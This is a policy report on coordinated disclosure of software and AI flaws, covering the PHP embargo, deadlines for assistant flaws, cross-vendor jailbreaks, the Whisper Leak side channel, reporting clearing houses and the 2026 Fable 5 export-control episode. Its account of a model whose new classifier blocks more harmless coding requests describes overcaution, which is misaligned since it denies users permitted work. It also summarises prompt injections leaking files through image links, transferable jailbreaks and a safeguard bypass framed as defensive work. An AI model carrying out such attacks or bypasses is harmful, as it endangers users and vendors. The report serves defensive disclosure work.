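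Attackers may not even need the finished patch. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, noticed attempts to find a flaw about ten minutes after a fix had gone up for discussion. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports that Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code. Websites constantly receive similar probes, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own test is more convincing, because his AI agents found the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch, according to *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026).

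The PHP flaws show what this means for an embargo. A group of companies kept them private for about ten weeks while maintainers prepared a fix. Then several things went wrong within three days:

- On 19 October 2026, rumours appeared on social media, and the PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day.
- Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and people began trying to reproduce it.
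- Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard released the fix before everyone else, which gave attackers something to study while most users had no patch.

Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds those reports unconvincing. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the rumours, and mass activity to soon after the release. The PHP Foundation found no working exploit among those circulating on 20 October. The attempted attacks may have failed, so both accounts could be right.

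The damage after the patch is clearer. A week later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network with ties to the US government. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the world had largely avoided mass hacks. The long embargo probably helped by giving Cloudflare and others time to prepare protections.

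A strict 30-day deadline would have been disastrous here, because it would have expired on 10 September, 41 days before the patch. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The maintainers probably could not have finished that by the deadline. Project Zero and Anthropic evidently need the exceptions in their policies. In this case, Project Zero would probably have used its exception for harm on a very large scale, and Anthropic its allowance for complex repairs.

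The flaws also show that a patch doesn't protect everyone. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the fix. Old versions no longer get updates, and Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, notes that PHP fixes reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach laptops. Releasing a patch sooner doesn't help those systems unless somebody also installs it sooner.

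### Should a serious flaw have a shorter deadline?

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because it holds that a flaw's severity affects how much harm an attacker can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it. Anthropic allows 15 fewer days for serious flaws.

Project Zero's premise is mostly right. Attackers look hardest where they have the most to gain, so they may well find severe flaws sooner. Even if they don't, a vendor with limited time should fix the worst flaws first, and a deadline that ignores severity gives it no reason to.

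However, a flaw's severity does not determine whether to publish it. If a flaw is twice as harmful, silence and publication both do twice as much harm, so the better choice stays the same. Severity matters more for how the vendor divides its time. Project Zero can ignore severity partly because it publishes only substantially severe flaws, whereas Anthropic also reports many lesser ones.

Severity ratings can also change quickly. A 2024 audit found one of the PHP flaws, but nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. The maintainers could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, and work stalled for months. In 2026, researchers with an AI model built working exploits in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. A policy that allowed more time for flaws considered minor would have allowed more time for this one.

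Anthropic's version has another weakness. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so an overworked maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a flaw moderate. But 15 days is a small incentive to misrate a flaw, and the maintainer usually knows the code better than Anthropic does.

### Maintainers who cannot keep up

A short deadline assumes that someone has time to fix the flaw. Many open-source projects depend on a few people, often volunteers. *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its programme that June, acknowledged that maintainers were already sorting through more reports with the same limited time.

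Stanley says that the flood of reports is making embargoes less reliable. Handling so many in private leads to accidents that reveal flaws before a fix is ready. Developers also ask public AI services for help with flaws still under embargo, and Stanley worries that the services might train on what the developers type. Colleagues replied that new data takes about six months to reach a model and that some business contracts forbid such training. Stanley considered making reports public on arrival so that more people could help, but decided for now only to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

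A deadline can't solve a shortage of labour. Suppose a project receives ten valid reports a week, repairs eight, and works through them in order. The backlog grows by two a week, so the project begins to miss a 90-day deadline after about a year, and a 30-day deadline after about four months. The shorter deadline helps only if it leads someone to pay for more maintainers, or if AI models take over enough of the repair work.

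Anthropic tries to ease this by including a suggested patch where it can and agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports. Pacing is considerate, but it means some flaws wait to be reported, and no deadline covers that wait. Others can rediscover those flaws just as easily as ones the maintainer is already working on.

### What changes when the vendor runs the software

A flaw that Wiz found in GitHub, the code-sharing service, allows a direct comparison between hosted and installed software. The flaw let anyone with permission to upload code run commands on GitHub's servers, and it also affected GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers run on their own machines. According to tl;dr sec, GitHub fixed the hosted service within six hours of the report. GitHub also searched its records for a trace the attack would have left, and confirmed that no attacker had used the flaw. Customers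 with the installed version had to upgrade and check their own logs.

A chatbot is like a hosted service because there is no patch for users to install or attackers to study. Project Zero's reason for dropping the wait after a fix therefore doesn't apply. But the only reasons to wait before publishing a fixed chatbot flaw are that the fix may be incomplete or that another company's assistant may have the same flaw.

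The vendor's records are a second advantage. GitHub could check whether an attacker already knew about the flaw, which the PHP maintainers could not do for millions of separate servers. OpenAI or Google could similarly search for attempts to use a newly reported route out of an assistant. A vendor would have a good argument for a few more weeks if it searched thoroughly and found nothing, but not if it refused to search.

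Rumours of a flaw also seem somewhat less dangerous for assistants, at least when the flaw is in the code. Madhavapeddy's agents could read the source code of the OCaml projects, while an attacker cannot read ChatGPT's and has to send each attempt to OpenAI, which may notice. But many attacks on assistants are written in ordinary language and require no source code. If a public warning says that an email can make an assistant leak files through image links, an AI agent can start writing such emails immediately. A safer warning would describe the harm and name the connection to switch off, without explaining how the attack works.

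The speed of rediscovery is harder to judge. Within the same few weeks of 2023, several people found the trick that made ChatGPT recite its training text, and they needed no source code or special equipment. Professionals, however, examined Copilot for about three months before they found EchoLeak. Daily rediscovery rates for assistants could therefore range from well under 0.2% to more than 20%, so a single deadline for all assistants would be based on a guess.

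Bug bounty platforms could replace the guess with data. Bugcrowd, for instance, presumably knows how often a second person reports the same flaw in ChatGPT within 30, 60 or 90 days. It could publish those rates without revealing any attack techniques. The rates would be only a lower limit, because they would leave out people who found a flaw and didn't report it, but they would still be better than no figure.

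### Could assistant vendors meet a 30-day deadline?

Judging by past fixes, assistant vendors would often miss a 30-day deadline. Of the six prompt injections with usable dates, only those in Notion AI and Comet were fixed within 30 days, and Comet's fix was incomplete. Fixes for ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and EchoLeak took longer, and the Gemini fix may have too.

These vendors did not have a 30-day deadline, though. A shorter deadline could prevent delays that had little to do with engineering, such as Notion's mistaken rejection and the four weeks of silence over ZombieAgent. It would help less in a case like EchoLeak, where Microsoft's first fix failed.

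Some classes of attack, such as jailbreaks, have no complete fix. A vendor can retrain a classifier against a new jailbreak within 30 days, but it can't rule out other jailbreaks however long it has. Extending the window to 90 days would therefore add very little protection, whatever the rate of rediscovery. This is a better argument for a short window on jailbreaks than any in the November policies, but it supports telling people about the weakness, not publishing the prompts.

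Project Zero's fixed publication date suits hosted assistants particularly well. Silvanovich says that deciding whether a flaw is fixed has always been difficult, especially for code that vendors don't ship to users. With a fixed date, someone who finds a jailbreak can publish without first settling whether it is fixed, and can report, for example, that the attack now succeeds one time in 500.

### Coding agents and AI browsers

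Assistants that run on users' machines are much closer to the software that the new policies cover. In February 2026 the security company Check Point published two flaws in Claude Code that had a CVE number and a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 (Jerry, 2026, *CVE-2025-59536*). OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers likewise covers software that the company distributes, but not jailbreaks.

Attackers also treat some of these products as ordinary software. The security company Pillar Security watched attempts to break into exposed copies of Clawdbot, an AI agent that people host themselves. Its report *Caught in the wild* describes how some attackers ignored the language model and sent commands straight to the program that connects it to the internet. Those commands could not have worked on Clawdbot and were probably meant for another product, but the attackers were looking for a conventional flaw,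 and their commands would have bypassed a classifier that screens prompts.

| Product | Can attackers study the fix? | Who is exposed after it? | How easily could others find the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed software, such as PHP | Yes | Everyone who hasn't updated, perhaps half of systems | More easily as models improve |
| Coding agent on a user's machine | Usually, by comparing versions | Everyone who hasn't updated | Like other software, or more easily if the attack is plain text |
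| Hosted assistant, data leak | No | Nobody, if the fix is complete | Anything from days to months of work |
| Hosted assistant, jailbreak | No, but they can test whether it still works | Third parties, if new wordings succeed | Easily for simple tricks |

Both of Project Zero's arguments therefore hold for coding agents. An attacker can compare the old and new versions and attack users who haven't updated, as with PHP. Plugin4Shell required users to update four different coding agents. A vendor can shorten that exposure by making its agent update itself, and should do so before asking a finder for more time.

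An AI browser is installed software, but the model that reads the page may run on the vendor's servers. A fix to the model's instructions can reach everyone the same day, while a fix to the browser's permissions has to reach each machine, though browser updates tend to arrive quickly. A finder should therefore ask the vendor where the fix takes effect. If it takes effect on the user's machine, the vendor has to both make the fix and deliver the update within the disclosure window.

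## Who coordinates when one flaw affects several companies' assistants?

At present, the person who found the flaw usually does the coordinating. CERT/CC will take over some cases and set a common publication date for all the vendors it believes are affected. Six leading AI companies share jailbreaks with one another, but several of their main competitors are outside the group. Researchers have proposed a clearing house for AI flaws, but only parts of one exist so far.

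### Why flaws carry over

Some flaws affect several companies' models because developers train them in similar ways, so a wording that gets past one model's refusals often gets past another's. Zou and colleagues' automated jailbreaks did this in 2023. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that jailbreaks still carry over from small open-weight models to leading commercial ones.

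Some flaws come from a shared design, such as putting the user's request and outside text into a single stream. Others, such as Plugin4Shell in four coding agents, come from a shared component. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could spread unnoticed to dozens of products built on the same technology.

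A flaw in one assistant doesn't always affect others, though. In FAR.AI's tests, two of the four models resisted attacks that worked on the other two. Someone who finds a flaw in one assistant therefore has to test the others, or ask their vendors to.

### Why an agreement with one vendor isn't enough

Suppose eight companies' assistants share a flaw, and one company fixes it in 20 days and wants to publish. Publishing then would expose users of the other seven assistants. If the finder waits for everyone, the slowest company sets the date. If each company had an independent 85% chance of finishing within 90 days, about the rate for Project Zero's reports, all eight would meet that deadline in 27% of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because a flaw that is easy for one company to fix is often easy for the rest.

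How much harm a slow vendor causes depends on the flaw. Each vendor that fixes a prompt injection protects its own users, even if the others do nothing. But someone who wants help with a weapon can use any assistant that still provides it, so fixing a jailbreak in seven of eight assistants may achieve little.

Separate agreements with each company don't solve the coordination problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic each want a say in publication, and some bounty NDAs may stop the finder from telling other vendors.

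### Whisper Leak

The best-documented attempt to coordinate many vendors concerns Whisper Leak, a flaw that lets an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted chat. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but adds only a fixed amount to the size of each piece, so anyone watching the connection can tell how long each piece is and when it arrives. Answers on the same topic tend to have similar patterns of length and timing.

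McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different wordings, and mixed these questions with 11,716 unrelated ones. They trained programs to pick out the money-laundering chats from recordings of the encrypted traffic, then tested the programs on wordings not used in training. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the money-laundering chats with no false alarms, even if only about one chat in 10,000 was on that topic.

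The leak is real, but its value for mass surveillance is less certain because that projection is fragile. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% straight to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the relevant chats. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test questions would produce exactly that drop. "No false alarms" therefore seems to mean none in a test of roughly that size, which is too small to show what would happen in 10,000 chats. The researchers acknowledge that they were extrapolating.

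Two Microsoft researchers began notifying vendors in June 2025. They reported notifying 28 providers, but 28 is also the number of models they tested, and only 11 companies hosted those models, so they may have notified fewer companies. Microsoft's security response centre helped with the notices, which meant that one of the affected vendors was coordinating its competitors' response.

| Vendor | Response | Days since notice, if it heard in June |
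|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fix in August 2025 | 32–91 |
| xAI | Fix in August 2025 | 32–91 |
| Mistral | Fix in September 2025 | 63–121 |
| Microsoft | Fix in October 2025 | 93–152 |
| Others | Some declined to fix it; several never replied | — |

The researchers published in November, after giving what they called "willing vendors" enough time. This rule is sensible because neither the fastest vendor nor the least cooperative one sets the date. A strict 90-day deadline would have exposed customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, even though Microsoft's own staff had found the flaw. Waiting longer would not have helped customers of the vendors that had refused. But the rule also lets a vendor gain time just by promising a fix.

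McDonald and Bar Or named the four vendors that had acted but not the ones that had refused or ignored them. The researchers advised users to prefer providers with a fix, use a VPN (a service that adds a layer of encryption to internet traffic), and avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust. That advice was a good reason to publish. The researchers also released their code, which could help an eavesdropper attack assistants that were still unfixed.

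The case also shows how one vendor's fix can reveal a flaw in other vendors' assistants. OpenAI added text of random length to each piece of an answer, in a field labelled "obfuscation". Developers who used its programming interface could see the field, probably months before publication, and could have guessed its purpose. The exposure probably did little damage, because other researchers had shown in 2024 that the sizes of encrypted pieces can reveal much of an answer. With a less familiar flaw, the first visible fix could reveal the problem for every affected company.

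The fixes are only partial. On one Microsoft-hosted model, random padding cut the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, on a scale where 100% is perfect. McDonald and Bar Or, who were Microsoft employees assessing their own company's fix, judged that the remaining risk was probably not practical to exploit with current techniques.

### CERT/CC and the common date

A neutral coordinator can set a date that no vendor controls. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one jailbreak that worked on eight assistants and another that worked on seven, with almost the same wording each time. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, and this common date gave the vendors unequal time to finish fixes. The first five had 50 days,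 Meta had 38 and X had 17.

Getting answers from vendors was harder than setting a date. Six of the notice's seven vendor entries record no statement, although the notice says that various vendors had made statements and changed their services. In the seventh, DeepSeek said it considered the report a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in its architecture. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, which may partly explain why most entries have no statement.

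That January, CERT/CC had also published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a notice about a jailbreak of a single assistant. CERT/CC runs a case-management system called VINCE, and an AI security team at the same institute helps review reports. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads that team, told Carnegie Mellon that finders tend to look at one model rather than at every vendor that might share its weakness. CERT/CC can check the other vendors and the companies that build on their models. The university expects CERT/CC to be part of the AI clearing house that recent US government initiatives have called for.

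### One report for every vendor

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that someone who wants to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. Two related projects try to reduce that work.

The earlier one is a 2025 paper with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard report listing the system tested, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to everyone who could help, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services and app makers. For sensitive flaws, it would set the disclosure period and handle requests to extend it.

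The later project, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), built the form after comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems let finders stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organisations. There was little sign that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Only CERT/CC and Google used their forms to ask whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, though recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

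The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail, so FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case. A finder can download the finished report or choose several recipients for it. Reports of child sexual abuse material don't go through the system, since even holding the evidence may be illegal, so FLARE-AI directs those finders to the authorities.

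FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. When it launched on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports, and Zhu and colleagues were still connecting the rest. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Even a finished version of FLARE-AI would solve only part of the problem, because it delivers reports but doesn't set a publication date. A finder who used it to contact eight vendors could get eight replies with different terms. To get a common date, the finder would have to include a coordinator such as CERT/CC among the recipients.

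### Sharing among the companies

The leading companies have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* notes that it had already helped alert researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

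The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. The rules also protect intellectual property and aim to keep the sharing within antitrust law. These limits matter because, as the forum acknowledges, companies stop sharing when they fear that competitors or regulators will use the information against them.

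Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum reports that this improved their safeguards, but doesn't say how many flaws they shared or fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much the members use the channel. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how often members use it.

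*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a more open exchange, drafted by a larger group of more than 120 organisations. SAFE would accept confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations promptly, and prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings. It would probably be more useful for learning from incidents than for deciding when to publish a jailbreak.

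| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the report | Common publication date? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Vendors it believes are affected | Yes | Operating |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients the finder chooses | No | Demonstration |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | Its members | Not in its published terms | Operating |
| SAFE | Organisations with incidents to share | Affected organisations | Not in the draft principles | Draft |
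| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house | Vetted users and researchers | All affected developers and relevant governments | Yes | Proposal |

### Would a clearing house work?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would accept jailbreak reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports on a common scale. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share defences. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release figures on how long each model's fixes took.

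A common scale for rating jailbreaks may be the easiest part of coordination. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed one based on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Anthropic had earlier published a draft scale that it wrote with industry partners.

A clearing house that stored working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger for any central collection of flaws, and reply that FLARE-AI keeps no reports. A clearing house couldn't fully copy that solution, because it would have to reproduce jailbreaks to grade them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared examples for training classifiers. They say the hosting should be secure, but don't explain how. The clearing house could limit the damage from a theft by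 deleting dangerous answers once it had graded a report, and by keeping the full text of jailbreaks offline. Vendors already hold similar collections from their own bounties, but a single theft from the clearing house could affect every vendor at once.

If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking during an embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be 15% with eight recipients and 43% with 28. The PHP embargo broke down after about ten weeks, while the Whisper Leak embargo seems to have held for about five months. But a finder who emails all eight vendors creates almost the same risk as the clearing house, which adds only itself and the governments it tells. The clearing house could also reduce the number of recipients by first testing which assistants have the flaw.

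A vendor that is slow to fix the flaw has a reason to ask for more time, since publication would show customers that it is behind its competitors. A vendor that has finished its fix has the opposite incentive, so the clearing house would need to set a date that binds both. If an important vendor had still not fixed the flaw by then, the clearing house could publish the flaw's effect and withhold the method for a while. Users would get a warning, and the vendor could not block it. The figures on fix times would also make delay embarrassing.

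Sharing defences could also help slow vendors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. A vendor that receives a working defence along with the jailbreak has less excuse to ask for an extension.

Funding is a weaker point, because if developers pay for the bounties, they could threaten to withdraw when the clearing house publishes something embarrassing. CERT/CC avoids this problem because CISA, the US cyber agency, sponsors its notices, but foreign companies may trust a government-funded body less.

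A clearing house could also struggle to keep up with reports. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, a CISA speaker described growing queues of software reports, doubts about who was responsible for some of them, and suppliers too busy to check them in time. An AI clearing house would face the same problems unless it turned away minor jailbreaks.

A clearing house limited to the Frontier Model Forum's members would leave out much of the market. Six of the 11 companies that hosted the Whisper Leak models are outside the forum: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Groq, Lambda, Mistral and xAI. Two of those six, Mistral and xAI, are among the four vendors named as having fixed the flaw. The forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies. SAFE's draft rules treat open and proprietary systems equally, and CERT/CC has no membership.

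Trust between developers is a harder problem than membership. If a jailbreak works on eight companies' assistants, sending it to all eight gives each company a way to attack the other seven. US companies may not want a Chinese competitor to have it, and Chinese companies presumably feel the same about US competitors. For an ordinary jailbreak, this is a poor reason to leave anyone out, since DeepSeek took part in CERT/CC's process and was the only vendor with a statement on record. If the jailbreak gets assistants to help with a biological weapon, the clearing house might first send a developer only a description and a warning, then supply examples once they had agreed on how the developer would handle them. Excluding the developer altogether would leave its model vulnerable.

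When a flaw affects an open-weight model, a clearing house should notify the companies that host the model as well as its developer. The developer can retrain the next version, but only the hosts can put a filter in front of the current one. Whisper Leak affected DeepSeek's R1 model on both DeepSeek's and Microsoft's servers, and each company had to change its own service. The clearing house can't reach people who run private copies, so it would have to base the publication date on when the hosted services could be fixed.

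## When must governments be told, and what can they do?

In the European Union and California, a vendor that learns of a flaw in its assistant generally has to tell the government only if someone has already exploited the flaw or come to serious harm. US federal reporting arrangements are voluntary. Governments can still respond forcefully to flaws they hear about in other ways. In June 2026, after a report about one jailbreak, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide for more than two weeks.

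### From release to withdrawal in four days

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

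Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software by presenting the work as an ordinary defensive task. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, adding that other companies' models were also a concern.

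Other accounts suggest the report was more deliberate. Axios reports that Amazon called officials that night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies had called by Friday morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was responding to a request rather than bypassing Anthropic.

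On Friday 12 June, at 1 pm Eastern time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm and required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

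Talks in Washington had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

On 13 June, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He also rejected Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor, arguing that a way to operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

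Anthropic's account doesn't really contradict the claim that it refused to withdraw Fable 5. Its officials argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same, and they kept the model running until the order arrived. The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is harder to accept, because a vendor can't retrain and test a classifier in 90 minutes, or even in a morning. It could have paused access while it worked, as Superhuman did with the vulnerable features of its email assistant. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have avoided the episode.

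Pausing a model that hundreds of millions of people can use is a much bigger step than disabling an email feature. Whether Anthropic should have paused the model depends on how dangerous the bypass was.

### How much did the bypass give an attacker?

Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They turned the model's output into test scripts partly by hand. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's paper described no new flaws in real software.

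Anthropic later checked whether weaker models could match the results. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, and the eight it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

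This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's paper gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. Tests on known and planted flaws can't rule out that the same approach would have got Fable 5 to find a flaw that no other model could. An official worried about Mythos would care most about that outcome. Anthropic saw no sign of it, but was assessing its own product.

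Moussouris also signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The signatories argued that models of this class are very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that withdrawing them mainly hurts defenders. Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is useful evidence of how security professionals viewed the order but adds little about the bypass.

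According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their discussions. If attackers were already using the jailbreak, even a vendor that thought it minor would have had a reason to act the same day.

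### What the fix achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

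The drawback is that Fable 5 now blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't published how many more, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Programmers are probably heavily affected, because the blocked behaviour closely resembles the repair work they do every day.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The second prediction has been right so far, but the first is harder to judge because the 99% figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic gives no result for reworded versions or for attackers who study the new classifier.

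The fix is also odd, because when the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. If the danger lay in those flaws, the fix may have achieved very little. It makes more sense as protection against the untested possibility that the bypass could give users access to abilities only Fable 5 has.

The case gives a rough fix time for a jailbreak. Amazon can't have reported the jailbreak before the model's release on 9 June, and the repaired model was back on 1 July, so the fix took at most 22 days. Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to hurry because its best public model was offline, but some of that time went on negotiation.

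### On what authority?

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). One section invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The same section rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing of new models, so the Commerce Department relied on older powers over exports.

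Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers. The Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It can also privately tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

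Both were legally questionable. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Companies had also relied on three opinions the department published between 2009 and 2014 for the view that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer, a company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order partly on these grounds.

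The controls ended before outsiders had tested them thoroughly. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that such a letter needs no formal sign-off from other departments. Asked about companies that don't volunteer their models, he replied that they now know the bureau has tools to limit distribution. A government can evidently use an export order to recall a model quickly, even if a court might later strike the order down.

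Outsiders cannot check the assessment Kessler mentioned. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time. The administration had also told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's bulletin on disclosure policy.

### What the case shows about reporting to a government

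A finder who tells a government loses control of what happens next. Any embargo the finder has agreed with the vendor doesn't bind the government. Jassy may only have wanted officials to know about a risk, but about a day later, foreign governments and British hospitals were discovering that they couldn't rely on a model they had just started using.

The case is poor evidence that reporting to a government gets flaws fixed faster. Amazon had already told Anthropic, which might have retrained the classifier in three weeks without any order. There is no way to know, because the government stepped in within days.

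The case is also poor evidence of how governments usually react, because relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes. With one case and several possible causes, we can't tell how much the jailbreak mattered.

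A comparison with Britain suggests that it was not the whole explanation. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. That sounds considerably worse than a narrow bypass, yet GPT-5.5 was still in use in June, when Anthropic tested it for comparison. US officials respond that no other model then on the market was as capable as Mythos, which would make a narrow bypass of a very capable model more serious than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one.

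The order could also discourage reporting. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. Amazon and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share jailbreaks on the understanding that recipients use them only for safety and security. There is no indication that Amazon's report went through the forum, but members may now be more careful about what they share with one another.

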